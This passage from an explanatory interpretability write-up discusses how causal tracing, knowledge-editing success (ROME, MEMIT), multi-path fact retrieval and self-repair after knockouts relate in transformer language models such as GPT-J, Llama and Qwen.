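The finding about position survives better than the finding about layers. ROME does work best at the subject's last token, as tracing would suggest. Park and Jo found the same with MEMIT in the diffusion models LLaDA and Dream, although edits at the subject's first token also worked well there. (In these models the first token can also hold information about the rest of the name.)

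Park and Jo then ranked windows of layers by tracing effect and by edit success. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream, where edits worked across a much wider range of layers than tracing had identified. So tracing and edit success can disagree even when averaged over many facts. Park and Jo chose their edit layers by trying them out rather than by tracing. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) chooses layers by their gradients, while *Moir* (2026) still uses tracing to decide where to edit.

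A second explanation is that an edit at one layer can override what the other layers supply. Hase and colleagues hypothesize that many layers could store a given fact, and that some of them happen to do so. Benz and colleagues describe one case in GPT-2 XL that fits this explanation. In the original model, "South" (for South Africa) became the logit lens's top word for Elon Musk's birthplace only at layer 42. After a ROME edit at layer 17 to change the answer to Germany, "Germany" was the top word by layer 24. The edit apparently added a strong push towards one word instead of rewriting the process that had produced the original answer.

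It is unclear whether one layer can stand in for another. Meng and colleagues based their conjecture partly on a finding that reordering a transformer's layers has little effect. Hase and colleagues object that swapping layers arbitrarily does great damage, so it should matter where information enters the stream. Both papers appear to cite the same 2021 study of BERT.

Part of the mismatch may also come from unreliable tracing of individual facts. Benz and colleagues traced the Space Needle's city to layer 18 with "The Space Needle is located in downtown" and to layer 14 with "You can find the Space Needle in downtown". Three wordings of the Eiffel Tower's location gave layers 12, 16 and 20, even though the model's weights hadn't changed. If these differences are mostly noise, they would weaken the traced layer's correlation with any other measure, including edit success. If the wording does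 change which layers matter, even a perfect trace wouldn't locate the fact in a single layer.

The form of the knowledge and later training can also shift the traced layer. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) traced rules in GPT-J and found the peak at layers 2 to 4 for formulas and descriptions of a rule, and at layers 13 to 15 for instances of it. In *Moir*, the peak for Qwen3 moved from layer 8 to layer 14 after instruction tuning.

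### Several paths to the same answer

Hochman and colleagues also tested which layers of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B have to process the subject before the model can answer. They used two operations on the subject's vectors, which they call lock and isolate.

Lock, described earlier, copies the subject's vector into all the higher layers to find the point where the subject needs no further processing.

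Isolate tests whether the model needs every layer up to that point. For example, the model should complete "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" with "German", and a second prompt about Bill Gates has the answer "English". Only a chosen set of layers processes Merkel's vector, and each one receives the output of the chosen layer before it. The layers in between get Gates's vector, so a later position that reads from them gets information about the wrong person. If the model still answers "German", it doesn't need the skipped layers.

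The search for a path is greedy, meaning it takes the largest possible jump at each step. In the researchers' illustration, sending Merkel's embedding straight to layer 5 makes the model output "English", but sending it to layer 4 works. The search then jumps from the output of layer 4 to layer 8. It continues until locking the latest output gives the right answer.

The resulting paths skipped at least one layer for 33.1% of facts in Llama and 78.6% in Qwen. Hochman and colleagues emphasise these gaps, but the gaps are much more common in Qwen. Two thirds of the Llama paths use every layer from the first to the end of the path.

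They then repeated the search without requiring the path to end so early. This produced a different path for 80.1% of facts in Llama and 82.7% in Qwen:

| | Llama 3.1 8B: main path, alternative | Qwen3 8B: main path, alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Average layer where the path ends | 4.6, 13.9 | 8.0, 18.1 |
| Average steps, counting the embedding as one | 5.9, 9.5 | 8.0, 10.5 |
| Average number of layers skipped | 0.7, 6.5 | 2.0, 10.4 |
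| Model fails if given only the path's final vector | 44.5%, 76.6% | 56.1%, 76.9% |
| Later positions must read from a layer on the path | 50.1%, 80.6% | 63.8%, 82.4% |

The fourth row comes from the earlier test, which used the wrong subject's vectors at all the lower layers. The alternative paths fail this test even more often than the main ones. Joining the start of a main path to the end of an alternative one also worked for about a third of the facts, so there are more paths than these two.

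#### Routes and stored copies

Hochman and colleagues conclude that models store facts redundantly across several layers. The evidence is good for several routes but weaker for several stored copies. Their own definition allows a layer to be necessary without storing any of the fact. The layer may only prepare the vector for a later lookup or convert the result into a usable form. Early layers have to assemble "Angela Merkel" from its tokens, and an entity cell may then identify her. A five-layer path could therefore include only one layer that links her to German.

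One test for a separate identification stage used Patchscopes to try to recover the subject's full name from vectors along the path. It succeeded on only 12.9% of main paths in Llama and 9.1% in Qwen. The model may therefore not form a clear representation of who the subject is before retrieving the attribute, although producing a whole name from one vector is a demanding test.

It is also unclear whether the alternative paths all retrieve the language at the subject's position. Isolate restricts layers only at that position, while every other position uses all its layers as normal. Four fifths of the alternative paths work only if later positions can read from them. In those cases, information about who the subject is may reach a later position, where an MLP looks up the language. Such a lookup would also explain why about 15% of all paths required later positions to read the right subject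 as early as layer 0, which surprised the researchers because the attribute should not have been there yet.

#### What the paths say about editing

Hochman and colleagues suggest that the subject's vector has to go through several transformations and that an edit can succeed at any necessary one, whether or not the fact is stored there. They ran no edits to test this. Their hypothesis would explain why editing works at several early layers, but probably not why ROME also works at layers 17, 21 and 25 of GPT-J. If GPT-J resembles Llama, the subject's vector is ready long before those layers, and none of them is a necessary step. These cases are easier to explain if edits override other layers. A direct test would be to edit the same facts both at layers on their paths and at layers outside them.

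The researchers note that a greedy search can miss valid paths and that they used only two limits on where a path could end, so the true number of paths is probably higher. They also don't know whether models ever use the alternative paths in a normal run. The alternatives could be leftovers from training that work only when someone forces the computation through them.

The depth of the alternative paths also depends on the method. When the researchers gave skipped layers an earlier vector for the right subject instead of the wrong subject's vector, the alternative paths ended later, at layer 17.7 rather than 13.9 in Llama and 20.9 rather than 18.1 in Qwen, but the paths' lengths hardly changed. According to the researchers, the wrong subject's vectors push the model towards "English", so it has to compute "German" earlier to outweigh them. The main paths barely moved, as expected, because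 the search required them to end early in both cases.

### When later layers make up for a knockout

When a knockout removes a component's output, later layers can make up for much of the loss, an effect called self-repair. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues investigated how self-repair comes about.

One study tested a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family on 1,209 factual prompts. For each layer, the researchers measured how much its output at the last position adds directly to the score of the model's answer. They then replaced that output with the same layer's output from other prompts and measured how far the score fell. The score should fall by at least the layer's direct contribution, because replacing the output can also disrupt the layers above, but for most layers and prompts it fell by less.

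To find out why, McGrath and colleagues compared what each later layer contributed before and after the knockout. On one prompt, when they knocked out the attention in layer 18, the attention in layer 20 contributed more. Some late MLPs normally reduce the score of the leading answer, and they reduced it less after a knockout.

The researchers illustrate both responses with a small network whose output is y = x + f. Suppose x is normally 3. In the first version, f is 0 when x is 3 but becomes 3 if someone sets x to 0, so the output is 3 either way. In the second, f is always −x, so the output is always 0. Setting x to 0 doesn't change the output in either version, even though x normally contributes 3 to it directly.

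The 70% compensation that Heimersheim and Nanda cite comes from this study. It applies to the middle layers and combines both responses. At that rate, knocking out a layer that contributes 10 to the answer's score lowers the score by only 3, so the layer looks less important than one that contributes 4 and has no backup.

The extra contribution from layer 20 appeared only after the damage, so this self-repair doesn't show that layer 20 also carries "Seattle" in a normal run. Some researchers had suspected that models learn self-repair from dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, but this model was trained without it.

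A researcher can prevent self-repair by holding the later layers at their original outputs. This works for a component at the last position, which adds directly to the answer's score, but not for the subject's position. A vector at "le" can affect the answer only through later attention, so holding those layers fixed would hide its whole effect. Replacing the subject's vectors at many layers together leaves the model less information to repair from. Hochman and colleagues stopped recall almost every time this way, but replacing so many vectors at once can't isolate the effect of a particular layer.

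*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect without any knockout. In five of the seven model families studied, including Llama 3 and Qwen2, each layer tends to undo part of what the previous layer has just written. The outputs of neighbouring layers had an average cosine of about −0.2, mostly in the first two thirds of the model. If the two outputs have the same length, the second cancels about a fifth of the first.

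The strength of the correction also depends on the previous layer's output. Suppose layer 15 writes 10 units along some direction and layer 16 removes 2. Knocking out layer 15 would lower the total along that direction by 8 units, because layer 16 would have nothing to correct. Patrawala and colleagues measured this on general text, so it is unclear how much of what the layers remove is factual. They found no such pattern in GPT-2, so the correction may complicate knockouts in Llama and Qwen more than it did in the early experiments on GPT-2 XL.
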